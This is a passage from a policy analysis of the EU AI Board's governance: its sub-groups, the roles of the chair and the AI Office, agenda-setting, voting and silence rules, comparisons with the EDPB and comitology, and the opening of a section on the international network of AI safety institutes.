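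The sub-group has time to deal with this, because the high-risk rules for medical devices now apply only from 2 August 2028. But the Commission must publish its own guidelines for regulated products by 1 August 2027, and those will address some of the same questions. If the sub-group revises its answers before the guidelines come out, it may have to revise them again.

### Staffing the groups

Between September 2024 and October 2025 the Board set up at least eight sub-groups:

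- general-purpose models
- regulatory sandboxes
- technical standards
- medical devices
- the rules of procedure
- transparency
- market surveillance
- notifying authorities.

A country that sends one representative and one substitute to each of eight working groups would have to fill 16 places. A large ministry can spread these across several teams, but in a small one the same two or three officials may have to fill most of them while also drafting the national law and answering companies' questions.

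Governments can send the same person to several groups and save travel by meeting online, but neither gives officials more time to read drafts. At the March 2025 Board meeting, members raised their lack of resources, and several asked for more consultation of member states and longer periods for it. A country that cannot keep up can still attend, but its official will tend to accept wording proposed by better-staffed countries. All 27 countries may then appear to agree on a text that only ten have studied.

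Neighbouring countries could reduce the burden by dividing the groups among themselves and sharing notes. For example, Latvia might follow the standards group closely while Lithuania followed the sandboxes group. The Board's rules do not prevent this, though each country would still have to appoint its own members. The Board could also help by closing temporary groups promptly or merging those that need the same experts.

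### Overlapping remits

Several groups can have a legitimate interest in the same question. If the clinic software detects panic less reliably in women than in men, the medical device sub-group could discuss what the manufacturer must document, and the standards sub-group could ask for a better standard on testing for bias. Notifying authorities would want to know whether the notified body should have found the problem, and market surveillance authorities would want to know whether to order a correction. The MDCG also has its own working groups on several of these subjects.

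Some overlap is useful because each group sees a different part of the problem, but it becomes harmful when two groups publish different advice or each expects the other to act. The transparency group is a likely place for this to happen. Its members come from ministries, but market surveillance authorities have to apply many of the same rules and can adopt recommendations on them in their own group.

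Terms of reference can prevent some of these conflicts by naming the group that leads on a subject and those it must consult. A joint document, like the one on medical devices, is a stronger safeguard because both committees must approve the same words. But it takes longer and would be excessive for a minor question about a form.

### Endorsement by senior members

Sub-groups report to the Board, so its senior members make the decisions in principle, but in practice they may have little opportunity to change a text. At the Board's March 2026 meeting, members discussed national AI strategies, the draft code on AI-generated content, the Omnibus negotiations and regulatory sandboxes. They then discussed and endorsed three reports by a sub-group, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Digital Watch reported that they endorsed further sub-group documents in June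 2026.

The three reports probably came from the standards sub-group, whose reports the Commission later listed among the documents the Board had endorsed. One was a guide to the standards for high-risk AI, one surveyed where countries wanted new standards, and one described related work in international organisations. Senior officials have little reason to rewrite such reports, and quick endorsement is a sign that the specialists did their job.

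A technical text is more worrying when it contains a choice that is partly political or ethical. The joint paper on medical devices, for example, advises that the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow a person to intervene in critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. The advice may well be right, but it limits human control over a machine during surgery. A health minister would probably want to know about it before the country's representative agreed, but a busy representative could easily miss it in a paper with more than 25 questions and answers.

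The specialists usually cannot commit their governments to a policy, so the Board's endorsement is supposed to do that. If the representative endorses the paper because the specialists agreed, and the specialists assumed the representative would check the policy, nobody has decided whether the government should commit to it.

Outsiders also have difficulty seeing where a choice was made. The Board's rules require the AI Office to publish the agendas, participants and minutes of Board meetings, but do not expressly extend this duty to sub-groups. A patients' organisation can read the final advice on surgical robots without learning whether any country objected to it.

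It would help if the sub-group added a one-page cover note to each paper, listing the points on which its members disagreed and those that involve more than a technical judgement. The Board could then discuss only these points. The AI Office could publish the note with the final document, after removing anything confidential. Writing the note would take little extra time for most papers, and the Board could require it in each group's terms of reference.

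## The chair, the secretariat and the agenda

The European Commission's AI Office does most of the work of calling meetings, putting sub-groups' texts on the agenda and sending them out, which has to happen before the Board's senior members can endorse them. The Office has no vote, but members cannot give one another orders and have to rely on persuasion, so whoever chooses the subjects, writes the first draft and keeps the record has considerable influence over the result.

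Suppose Latvia wants the Board to discuss whether panic-detecting software falls under the ban on emotion recognition at work. The rules would allow the item to go first on the agenda, with a paper on the monthly worker scores, or last, with no paper. In the first case the other countries will probably arrive with a position, while in the second most representatives will say they need to consult at home.

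### Who prepares a meeting

Under Article 65 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a member state's representative chairs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, while the AI Office provides the secretariat, convenes meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The Board's own rules must cover how it selects its chair, how long the chair serves and what the chair does. The table gives the details from the Board's 2024 rules.

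| Task | AI Office | Chair | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a meeting | Convenes it after consulting the chair | Can require one | Can require one by simple majority |
| Agenda | Writes the draft | Comments on the draft | Can suggest items, and can change the agenda when the meeting opens |
| Papers | Sends them at least seven days ahead | Can allow three days in urgent cases | Can comment before any vote |
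| Minutes | Writes them within 30 days | Is responsible for them | Can ask for corrections within seven days |
| Sub-groups | Proposes their terms of reference, chairs them and provides their secretariat | Comments on the terms | Adopt the terms, and can elect a co-chair for a group they sit on |
| Letters to the Board | Receives them on the chair's behalf | Is the addressee | No role |

Latvia's best route to a proper discussion is a reasoned request. If at least three countries make one, the AI Office "should" add the item to the draft agenda. EU legal texts normally use "shall" for a duty, so the countries have a strong claim, but probably not a right, to have it added. If fewer than three ask, the Office and the chair only have to consider the suggestion.

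Latvia could also propose the item on the day, because the Board adopts its agenda at the start of each meeting. By then it would be too late to circulate a paper with the usual notice. The AI Office sends the draft agenda with the invitation, 30 days before an in-person meeting, so a country that wants a serious discussion has to find its two allies more than a month ahead.

The seven-day rule for papers is also demanding, because it normally leaves only five working days. In that time Ireland, for example, might have to send a draft to several of its fifteen authorities, collect their answers and settle any disagreement. The AI Office has usually had the text for much longer. With five days to read a draft, an official can correct errors but will rarely be able to propose a different approach.

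According to the European Commission's published minutes of the March 2025 meeting, the chair, from Poland, introduced each of the six substantive items, and the Commission or its AI Office then gave the first presentation on every one. The two proposals from individual members were both about procedure. One was to review the Board's rules, and the other concerned the level of detail in the minutes. But members could still influence later agendas. Several stressed the importance of technical standards, and the Board agreed to give standards a separate item at its next meeting.

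This was one meeting, held when the Office had many new documents to explain, so it does not prove that the Office always sets the direction. National officials might have chosen much the same subjects.

#### The written record

The AI Office wrote those minutes too. It recorded that "several" members wanted longer consultations and that a representative proposed reviewing the rules, but it did not name the countries or the representative. Anonymity lets officials speak more freely, but it makes the minutes less useful to a national parliament that wants to know what its government said, or to a country that later wants to prove it raised a problem early.

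The minutes include criticism of the Commission's own consultations, which is some evidence that the Office records unwelcome comments. Members have a chance to correct the text, but the rule on corrections contains a mistake. Read literally, it treats minutes as accepted if a member *has* objected within seven days, when the intended condition is presumably that no member has objected.

### The dispute over the rules

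Before the Board existed, governments and the Commission disagreed about who should run it. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission would have chaired the Board, convened it and prepared its agenda. The final law gave the chair to a member state but left the other tasks with the Commission.

The argument then moved to the rules of procedure, which the Board based partly on the Commission's standard rules for expert groups. These groups advise the Commission, and its officials often chair them. A week before the Board adopted its rules in September 2024, the regulatory news service MLex reported that national representatives had significantly amended the draft to reduce the Commission's influence (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board’s procedures, structure*).

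Until the end of 2025, the Board's chair would change every six months, from Hungary to Poland to Denmark, the order in which these countries held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The Board had to decide by 1 January 2026 on a permanent system for choosing its chairs.

#### The review group

The rules provided for an automatic review after two years, but in March 2025, six months after adopting them, the Board agreed by consensus to set up a sub-group to review them.

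The AI Office organised the nominations. Its director wrote to governments' ambassadors to ask for one representative and one substitute from the relevant ministries, with expertise in procedural rules and governance structures (Sioli, 2025, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Rules of Procedure’ AI Board sub-group*). The letter is dated 2 April, but she signed it on 22 April, and Estonia's justice ministry registered it on 28 April, 17 days before the deadline for names.

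The arrangement was awkward because the Office would have chaired, perhaps with a co-chair from a member state, a group whose subject included the Office's own powers. The Office could not have blocked a reform this way, since only the member states vote on the rules, but it could have influenced how quickly the group worked and which options it discussed first.

#### Austria's proposal

At one stage, MLex expected an elected chair to replace the six-month rotation from early 2026 (*EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head*, undated).

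In October 2025 Austria proposed going much further by strengthening the elected chair, clarifying the AI Office's role, reforming the procedures for meetings and decisions, and redefining how the Board dealt with its working groups. According to *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the plan could have significantly reduced the Commission's influence, but it was unclear how many countries supported it. Senior officials were due to discuss the plan on 24 October.

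The AI Act limited what Austria could achieve. The Act assigns the secretariat and the preparation of the agenda to the AI Office, so the Board's rules cannot take either away. The rules could, however, let national officials chair sub-groups, use "shall" instead of "should" for agenda requests, or require the Office to get the chair's approval for a draft agenda. Such changes would decide who prevails when the chair and the Office disagree about what the Board should discuss.

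By early November, governments were considering a staged reform. They had to decide how long an elected chair would serve and how often the Board could renew the term. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* that a first election could be held as early as December.

Governments failed to agree in time on how to approach changes to the Board's rotating leadership. In late November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that they were likely to extend the rotation until June 2026, which would give Cyprus the chair. The rotation continued beyond June, and Ireland took over from Cyprus. Ireland chaired the ninth meeting on 17 September 2026, when the Board's governance was again on the agenda, according to techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026).

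#### The new rules of November 2026

The Board endorsed new rules of procedure on 18 November 2026, more than ten months after its own deadline. Members will now elect the chair to a two-year term. The next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under the new rules, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

The Commission announced the elected chair as one of several notable changes but did not describe the others. It is therefore unclear whether Austria's other ideas survived, including those on the AI Office's role and the working groups. It is also unclear whether a chair can serve a second term. These details will largely determine how much the reform matters. The election will change who chairs the Board more than what it discusses if the Office still drafts the agenda and the chair only comments on it.

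The handover also raises a practical problem, because Ireland's Council presidency ends on 31 December 2026. If members wait until the March meeting to elect the new chair, either Ireland will have to stay on for a few weeks or the AI Office will prepare the reformed Board's first meeting without a chair to consult.

### Rotation or election

#### Continuity

Rotation gave each chair little time. According to the European Commission's list of meeting dates, Hungary had one meeting after the Board adopted its rules, and Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland had two each. A chair could open a discussion at the first meeting and try to close it at the second, but anything longer passed to another government. At the same pace, a chair elected for two years would run about eight meetings.

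Short terms for the chair strengthen the secretariat, because the AI Office may be the only participant that can tell a new chair why an item has been delayed for a year. Council presidencies partly reduce this problem by preparing long before their term and coordinating with the countries before and after them. The Board's experience in autumn 2025 was nevertheless discouraging, because the chair passed from Denmark to Cyprus while the method of choosing a chair was still undecided.

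Other EU bodies have chosen terms longer than two years. The management board of EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, elects its chair and deputy by secret ballot for four years, renewable once. If the chair cannot attend, the deputy takes over automatically, and if neither can, the longest-serving member does. The AI Board needs a similar rule for absences more under election than it did under rotation, when the presidency country could send another official.

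The AI Board's membership terms could cut short a chair's two-year term. Representatives serve for three years, so one who joined in September 2024 and became chair in March 2027 would end their first term as a member that September. They could finish their two years as chair only if their government reappointed them. At EMSA, a chair who stops being a member also stops being chair. If the AI Board follows the same principle, it could lose its chair after a change of government in one country.

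BEREC, the committee of telecoms regulators, elects its chair for only one year, which keeps the job manageable for someone who also runs a regulator. The future chair normally spends the previous year as a vice-chair, and so knows the files before taking over.

#### Neutrality

A chair chosen by rotation doesn't have to campaign for the post, and so owes no favours. Any national bias lasts only six months. If the Board had kept following the order of Council presidencies, Italy would have taken the chair in the first half of 2028 and Latvia in the second. Latvia could have waited for a friendlier chair before bringing up the panic detector again, but the company would have been selling it in the meantime.

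The link to the Council presidency caused a different problem. According to the European Commission, the Cypriot presidency reported on the Digital Omnibus negotiations at the Board's meeting in March 2026, a week after the Council had agreed its negotiating mandate. Cyprus was running the Board while representing governments in talks that would reduce the Board's role in assessing codes of practice. There is no sign that Cyprus misused this position, but a chair with no part in the talks could more easily have said that the Board had an interest of its own.

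A candidate for chair might win votes by promising several governments to keep an embarrassing subject off the agenda, such as a comparison of how many inspectors each country employs. A chair who hopes for a second term has more reason to keep such promises, so a single, longer term would be safer. A secret ballot would also help, since members could vote against a large neighbour without consequences. The Board could further separate the role of chair from that of national representative by having the chair's alternate cast the national vote, as the Economic and Financial Committee does.

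#### Workload

The chair has to read every paper, settle disputes over the agenda and speak for the Board between meetings. The 2024 rules provide no pay for this and no staff apart from the AI Office's secretariat. A country that holds the Council presidency has usually brought in extra officials for six months, some of whom can help the chair. An elected chair from a small ministry would do the same job for two years with the ministry's existing staff.

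Elections may favour large or well-funded governments. Rotation gives every country a turn, but with 27 countries, each chairs only once every thirteen and a half years. Countries also take their turn whether or not they are ready. Hungary chaired the Board in late 2024 and, according to the Greek press, still had not chosen a national AI authority two years later.

On balance, election suits the Board better, mainly because a chair who leads only two meetings cannot realistically challenge the secretariat. But this advantage depends on the chair having some help. Governments already discuss lending officials to one another's institutions. techUK reported that the September 2026 agenda included a possible scheme for market surveillance authorities to send staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Lending the chair two or three officials would probably do more for the Board's independence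 than amending its rules again.

### How data protection authorities solved the problem

The AI Board's new arrangement closely resembles one that the EU's data protection authorities used to have. Their Article 29 Working Party elected its chair for two years, and the European Commission provided its secretariat. The EU changed both the chair's term and the provider of the secretariat when it replaced the Working Party with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

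| | Article 29 Working Party | EDPB | AI Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's term | Two years, renewable | Five years, renewable once | Two years |
| Who prepares the agenda | The chair, who could act on a request from any member or the Commission | The chair | The AI Office |
| Who provides the secretariat | The Commission | The European Data Protection Supervisor | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
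| Who instructs the secretariat | The Commission, as the staff's employer | The EDPB's chair alone | The Commission, as the staff's employer |

EDPB members elect the chair and two deputies from among themselves by simple majority. The first chair was Andrea Jelinek, who led the Austrian authority, and in May 2023 members elected Anu Talus of Finland to succeed her. The chair serves for five years, long enough to see a major dispute through from the first objection to a court ruling, or close to one.

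The deputies also make the committee less dependent on one person. When the chair had to leave for the afternoon during a plenary meeting in November 2025, a deputy took over. According to the minutes (EDPB, 2026), members also added three items to the agenda that day, changed the draft minutes of an earlier meeting before adopting them, and approved a separate public version. These are routine matters, but they show members correcting what the secretariat has prepared.

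The European Data Protection Supervisor hosts the EDPB's secretariat, but it is also a member of the EDPB and sometimes disagrees with the national authorities. The GDPR therefore requires secretariat staff to take instructions only from the EDPB's chair and to report through a different management line from the Supervisor's other staff. As a result, an employee who drafts a decision for the EDPB does not need the Supervisor's approval for its content.

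Having a secretariat outside the Commission matters most in disputes. In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB needed a text that criticised one member's draft decision and rejected some of the other members' objections. If the Commission had employed the drafters, companies could have argued that a political institution was influencing the decisions of independent regulators. The AI Board takes no such decisions, so it has less need for a separate secretariat.

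The EDPB's secretariat is free of instructions from its host, the Supervisor, but its money comes through the Supervisor's budget, and it can still be too small for its work. In 2022 the EDPB and the Supervisor jointly warned the European Parliament and the Council that the funding planned for the following year was too low for their growing workload.

### Whether the Commission should run the secretariat

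The main argument for leaving the secretariat with the AI Office is that the Office has people who understand the subject. Member states already struggle to find such people, and a new secretariat would have to recruit from the same small group, perhaps taking some from national authorities. The Office can also use the Commission's lawyers, translators and meeting rooms, which a committee of 27 countries would otherwise have to pay for.

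Having the Office as secretariat also helps because the Office helps write the Commission's guidelines. If a Latvian inspector points out that a draft guideline doesn't cover scores derived from voice recordings, the people who can correct it may be in the room. A separate secretariat would have to pass the comment on and hope somebody acted on it.

But the same proximity creates a conflict of interest. The Board advises the Commission on documents that the AI Office prepares, and the Office then plans the meeting at which members discuss them. The Office is also an enforcer. If several national authorities thought it was too slow to act on the cases they referred to it, they would have to ask the Office to put its own delays on the agenda, write the background paper and record the criticism. Even honest staff could describe the problem in the terms most familiar to them.

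The conflict is smaller when the Board discusses a matter in which the Office has no stake, such as how national authorities should share inspection reports. The Office may then be more neutral than a national government. For example, it has no reason to prefer Latvia's reading of the emotion-recognition ban to Italy's, unless the Commission has already published its own view.

Moving the secretariat out of the Commission would require a change to the AI Act, which the EU legislature has only just finished amending. An easier option would be to copy the EDPB's safeguards within the AI Office. A small team could work only on the Board's business and take instructions from the elected chair, while other staff continued to write guidelines and enforce the law. The Board could ask for this but not impose it, because the Commission decides how to organise its departments.

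The members could do more through their own rules, if the November 2026 text has not done so already. They could give any three countries the right to an agenda item, let a national official chair a sub-group that reviews the Office's work, and allow a country that criticises a document to attach its own page to the background paper. None of these changes would take expertise away from the Board. In the case of the panic detector, Latvia could describe the worker scores to the other members in its own words before they read the Office's summary.

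## How decisions are taken: consensus, votes and silence

Whether the AI Board adopts a draft opinion on the panic detector can depend on how the Board treats countries that say nothing. The Board can adopt a text by consensus, by a written vote or by a formal vote at a meeting. Silence helps the draft in a consensus decision or a written vote, but counts against it in a formal vote at a meeting.

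### Decisions at a meeting

The European Artificial Intelligence Board's 2024 rules set out these steps for opinions, recommendations and other documents:

1. The AI Office sends members the draft, normally seven days before the meeting, and the agenda should identify the documents that members will vote on.
2. Members can make statements about the draft before any vote, and the final text must take these into account.
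3. If no member objects, the chair can declare that the Board has adopted the document by consensus.
4. If any member asks for a formal vote, the chair must hold one.
5. The document passes if a simple majority of the Board's members, 14 of 27, vote for it.

Consensus here means only that nobody objects. Suppose five countries support the draft opinion, Italy opposes it, and the other 21 are unsure and stay quiet. If Italy doesn't voice its objection, the chair can declare the opinion adopted. If Italy asks for a vote and the 21 abstain, the opinion fails because only five countries voted for it.

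The Board's rules require a majority of its members, so 14 countries must vote in favour, however many are present. Many committees count only the votes cast, so with 20 countries present, 11 votes to 9 would be enough. Under the Board's rules, an absent country has the same effect as one that votes against.

This threshold also guarantees a minimum attendance for formal votes, but the rules set no minimum for consensus. The European Commission's minutes of the March 2025 meeting list 26 member states as participants, all except Romania, and record five decisions by consensus. If the list is correct, the Board can agree "by consensus" on behalf of a country that did not attend.

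The same minutes record no formal vote. Most of the persuasion had happened earlier. The AI Office had circulated a written list of decisions, the sub-groups had discussed their own terms of reference, and a technical briefing had produced the plan for joint communication and compliance support that members adopted. Members postponed the European Parliament's request for observer status instead of voting on it. A committee that works this way rarely needs to count votes, but it can leave awkward questions unresolved for a long time.

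### The written procedure

When a text cannot wait for the next meeting, the chair and the AI Office can propose a vote by correspondence. They may first open a comment period of at least 14 days. To hold the vote, the AI Office sends out the document and sets a deadline of at least five working days. It must report the result within three days of the deadline.

Consensus does not apply in this written procedure. The threshold is again a simple majority of members. A country that fails to reply in time counts as agreeing, whereas one that stays silent in a formal vote at a meeting counts as abstaining. The table compares the results of the two methods when countries respond in the same way.

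| Countries' responses | Vote in writing | Formal vote at a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 13 against, 14 silent | Adopted, because the 14 count as agreeing | Rejected, because nobody votes in favour |
| 13 against, 13 silent, 1 replies that it abstains | Rejected, with only 13 in favour | Rejected |
| 14 against, 13 silent | Rejected | Rejected |
| 6 in favour, 4 against, 17 silent | Adopted by 23 to 4 | Rejected, with only 6 in favour |

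In the first row, the Board adopts a document that 13 countries oppose and no country has said it supports. The 13 cannot stop this by asking for a discussion, because moving a written vote to a meeting takes a simple majority of all members, which is 14. They could ask the chair to use the power to call a meeting, but the rules do not say whether that would halt a vote already under way.

The second row depends on a literal reading of the rules, under which only a failure to respond counts as agreement. An official who replies "we abstain" has responded, and so has not agreed. An undecided country that wants to avoid helping a draft should therefore reply that it abstains rather than stay silent.

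Thirteen objections would probably lead the chair and the AI Office to withdraw the draft. In the last row, which is more realistic, a text could become the Board's position with six countries clearly behind it, while the other 17 had no view, no time or an official on leave. A country whose regulators had not yet settled on a common position by the deadline would also count as agreeing.

Sub-groups can use the written procedure too. If a country's specialist misses the deadline in the sub-group and its Board representative then misses the deadline for the final text, the country could agree twice without any of its officials having read the document.

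#### The votes on the two codes

The Board probably used the written procedure for its two most important acts, the assessments of the codes of practice for general-purpose AI and AI-generated content. The assessments are dated 1 August 2025 and 9 July 2026, and the European Commission lists no Board meeting on or near either date. The closest earlier meetings were on 30 June 2025, before the first code was final, and on 11 June 2026, a day after the second code was published.

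The deadlines fit this explanation. The final text of the first code appeared on 10 July 2025. A 14-day comment period followed by five working days for the vote would have ended on 31 July, one day before the assessment. In the second case, the Commission issued its opinion a day before the Board did. If members had the minimum five working days to vote, they must have received their draft before the Commission's opinion was final.

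Both votes would then have taken place in July, when many officials are on holiday, and any country that did not answer was counted in favour. At that time the Board's assessment had legal consequences for companies that signed a code, so the silence rule affected those companies as well as the Board's own papers.

Silence may still have meant real agreement. According to the European Commission, member states had commented on the second code through the Board, and the drafters had used those comments in the version that members discussed in March 2026. An official whose comments had already changed the text had little reason to write again in July. But an outsider cannot tell whether a silent official agreed with the text or never read it.

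The rule does solve a practical problem. If silence counted against a draft, 14 countries would have to reply to every routine paper within a few days, and a guide to technical standards could fail because some officials were away on a public holiday. The Board could keep the rule and publish how many countries had expressly agreed, how many had objected and how many had not replied, so that readers could judge how much support a document had.

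### What the rules of November 2026 may have changed

The figures above come from the 2024 rules, which applied up to the Board's tenth meeting. The European Commission did not mention any change to voting when it announced the replacement rules.

Article 65 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires a two-thirds majority for the rules of procedure, so the rules themselves could not have changed that figure. Two-thirds is 18 of the 27 countries, which means any ten can block a reform. Supporters of an elected chair needed four more votes than an ordinary opinion requires. This may help explain why, as Bertuzzi reported, governments had failed to agree in time in late 2025.

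Article 65 leaves the other "detailed arrangements for voting" to the Board. The Board could have changed the 14-vote threshold, the deadlines or the silence rule by the same two-thirds majority, so these rules are less certain for meetings from March 2027 onwards. The 2024 rules also left open whether silence could count towards the 18 votes needed to amend them in writing. Counting silence would be unwise, because a few active countries could then change the rules while the others were busy.

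### Why unanimity would be fragile

The Board tries to reach consensus, but a single objection can at most force a vote. Under a strict unanimity rule, one objection would block the decision, and with 27 members this would happen often even if each member rarely objected.

If each of the 27 countries independently objects to a draft with probability *p*, the probability that none objects is (1 − *p*)²⁷.

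| Chance that a given country objects | Chance that all 27 agree |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 90% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 6% |

When a single objection can block a draft, countries that rarely object can still block most drafts between them. If each of 27 countries independently objected to one draft in 20, about three in four drafts would fail. For nine in ten to pass, each country could object to only about one in 250. Under majority rule, a draft would fail only if at least 14 countries objected, which would almost never happen at the one-in-20 rate.

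However, countries do not object independently. They read the same draft, so a badly written definition will annoy many of them at once. A company that sells in every member state can send the same complaint to 27 ministries. Countries with similar industries or regulators tend to share worries, and some small delegations wait to see what a larger neighbour does.

This makes unanimity easier to reach on most texts and nearly impossible on the others. Suppose no country objects to nine drafts in ten, while half the countries object to the tenth. Each country still objects to 5% of drafts on average, but the committee now adopts 90% of them unanimously instead of 25%. It fails to agree on the contested draft, for example an opinion on whether the panic detector is illegal, where authorities most need a common answer. The share of drafts adopted unanimously is therefore a poor measure of how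 well a committee handles disagreement.

The rule also affects how members behave. Under unanimity, a country can threaten to object to a document it doesn't much mind to win a concession on another. But an official who would be the only objector among 27 may stay quiet out of embarrassment. The first effect makes agreement less likely than the table shows and the second makes it more likely, and nobody can say in advance which will be stronger.

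### Comitology: votes that can stop the Commission

National officials also vote on AI in a different kind of committee, where the result has legal force. Under a system called comitology, these committees usually vote on a draft implementing act, which sets binding details under an EU law, before the Commission adopts it. The Commission chairs the committees, which consist of member states' representatives (European Commission, 2024).

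The AI Act has its own Artificial Intelligence Committee, separate from the AI Board. It votes under the "examination procedure", which requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes what happens after each possible result.

| Result of the vote | What it requires | Consequence |
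|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion | A qualified majority in favour | The Commission adopts the measure |
| Negative opinion | A qualified majority against | The Commission cannot adopt it |
| "No opinion" | Neither majority | The Commission may adopt it, with three exceptions |

The exceptions apply when the measure concerns certain sensitive fields, such as financial services or the protection of health and safety, when the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or when a simple majority of the committee's members oppose the draft. After a negative opinion or a blocking "no opinion", the Commission can submit an amended draft to the committee or take the original to an appeal committee. The Commission cannot adopt the draft if the appeal committee votes against it, but may do so if there is no qualified majority either way.

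Suppose 13 countries vote against a draft and 14 abstain. On the AI Board, the draft fails. In a comitology committee, there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, and the opponents are one vote short of the simple majority that would block it. The Commission could therefore adopt the draft unless one of the other two exceptions applied. In this example, abstaining helps block the draft on the Board but leaves the decision to the Commission in the committee.

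Comitology committees also take population into account, while the AI Board gives each country one vote. The 14 smallest member states have only about 12% of the EU's inhabitants, but they could adopt an AI Board opinion against the other 13. In a comitology committee they could not approve anything on their own. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, so there is no qualified majority without at least one of them. Large countries would hardly accept one vote per country for measures that bind them, but they lose little by accepting it for advice they can ignore.

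Comitology committees can also vote in writing, and silence counts as agreement there too. But under the EU's general regulation on these committees, a single member can end the written procedure, and the chair must then call a meeting, unless the underlying law provides otherwise. The AI Board's 2024 rules lack this safeguard. If the Board adopted it, a threshold of one country may be too low, since a cautious official could delay every paper. Three would be sensible, because the Board already uses that number for requests to add an agenda item.

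#### How often committees say no

In 2024 the committees on digital policy gave 43 positive opinions and no negative ones, and every vote reached a qualified majority. The Artificial Intelligence Committee met once that year and gave no opinions. Refusals elsewhere were rare. The committee for the European Solidarity Corps, a volunteering programme for young people, gave two positive opinions and one negative, and two agricultural votes produced no qualified majority for or against.

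A committee's power to block a draft may have most of its effect before the meeting. A Commission official who expects to lose will normally change the draft or postpone the vote. Neither step appears in these totals, so they do not show that the votes are a formality. The AI Board has less of this influence because the Commission can usually proceed without its approval.

The rules for the AI Act's scientific panel had to go through this procedure because *Article 68* required the Commission to set up the panel by an implementing act. The text on EUR-Lex covers, among other things, the expertise that the call for candidates should ask for, including knowledge of fundamental rights and equality. National officials therefore had a binding vote on how the Commission would recruit its experts, but they have only an advisory role on the Board when those experts warn about a model.

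According to SpringLex's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the same regulation requires the panel's rules to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". The secretariat proposes these rules, and the panel adopts them by simple majority with the secretariat's agreement. Silence is harder to justify among scientists than among officials. A government that does not object to a routine paper has at least accepted it politically, but an expert's silence does not make a technical assessment more reliable if the expert has not read it.

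#### The advisory procedure

Some comitology committees only advise the Commission. Under the advisory procedure, a committee decides by simple majority if it votes. The Commission must take utmost account of the result but can depart from it. The Digital Services Committee, which deals with the EU's law on online platforms, gave 22 positive opinions under this procedure in 2024.

This is the closest match in comitology to the AI Board's present role on codes of practice, where its opinion has the same weight. The main difference is that the Commission chairs the Digital Services Committee, while a national representative chairs the Board.

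### Whether to vote on advice

The argument for consensus is that the Board's opinions are not binding, so they work only if national authorities choose to apply them. If the Board decides by 14 votes to 13 that the panic detector is banned, the 13 can carry on as before, and the company's lawyers can point to 13 governments that agree with them. If all 27 accept the text, the lawyers have no dissenting governments to cite.

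Countries can often reach consensus by removing whatever they disagree about from the text. For example, Latvia might propose the sentence "Software that scores workers' emotions for managers falls under the ban, even if it also sends safety alerts." If Italy objected, an hour of negotiation might produce a sentence everyone accepts, such as "Authorities should take all relevant uses of the software into account." Latvia could still ban the software under that wording, and Italy could still allow it. An inspector in a third country would not learn from it what to do about the scores.

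If the Board had instead adopted Latvia's sentence by 17 votes to 10, companies would know how 17 countries read the ban, and inspectors in those countries would have a clear text to work from. The other ten countries would be as free as before. Such a vote reduces the number of different readings and shows where disagreement remains, though it does not produce uniform enforcement.

The possibility of a vote also changes the negotiation. If Italy knows that 17 countries support the strict sentence, it has a reason to ask for something precise, such as an exception for software that deletes its recordings after each alert. If it knows that the Board never votes, it can wait for a vaguer draft. Any member's right to demand a vote is therefore useful even if members seldom use it, as long as they believe somebody might.

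A simple majority suits the AI Board better than a higher threshold would. Members who lose a vote there do not have to carry out the decision, unlike an authority that loses a dispute in the EDPB, so they need less protection from the majority.

#### Recording dissent

A vote is most informative when readers can see who disagreed and why. The Board's 2024 rules do little to ensure this. Members can make statements before a vote, but the rules do not require the Board to attach these statements to the document or publish the vote count. A country can ask during a meeting for the minutes to record its position, but it cannot do so in a written vote.

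Members of the public can request documents that the Board holds under the EU's general law on access to documents, but they may still find it difficult to learn how a particular country voted. The Commission has refused to release papers showing individual countries' positions in comitology committees, and applicants have challenged those refusals in court. In June 2023 the General Court held that such votes form part of "deliberations and preliminary consultations" within the Commission, according to the European Commission (2024). EU law lets an institution withhold documents of that kind if releasing them would seriously undermine its decision-making. The ruling concerned comitology, so it is uncertain how a court would treat votes on the AI Board.

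There are reasons to keep some votes private. An official may support a strict reading of the ban on its merits but not want to explain this to an employers' association at home. Publishing every vote could also turn technical questions into tests of national loyalty, and ministries would then give their officials tighter instructions.

A short minority statement, like the dissenting views that the Economic and Financial Committee reports, would avoid much of this. On the AI Board, the countries that opposed Latvia's sentence could add a paragraph saying that they accept emotion scores where a safety regulator has approved them, and each country could decide whether to sign. Inspectors would then have a clear majority view and a clear exception to argue about. The Board could simply start attaching such statements to its opinions when a member asks.

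## The international network of AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes is not based on a treaty or statute, and no terms of reference for it appear to be public. Nine countries and the European Union take part voluntarily, and any of them can withdraw. The AI Board, by contrast, has rules on who votes, how many votes a text needs and how to interpret a member's silence.

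### From the Seoul statement to a new name

Ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards the network at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, according to the British telecoms innovation body UKTIN. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that their statement of intent set no specific goals and only listed what cooperation "may include", such as shared research and jointly developed tests. Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined later, which brought the membership to ten, including the EU.

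The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members intend to pursue these "in line with our mandates", and each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". An institute can therefore withhold a result without breaking its commitments if its government forbids sharing it.

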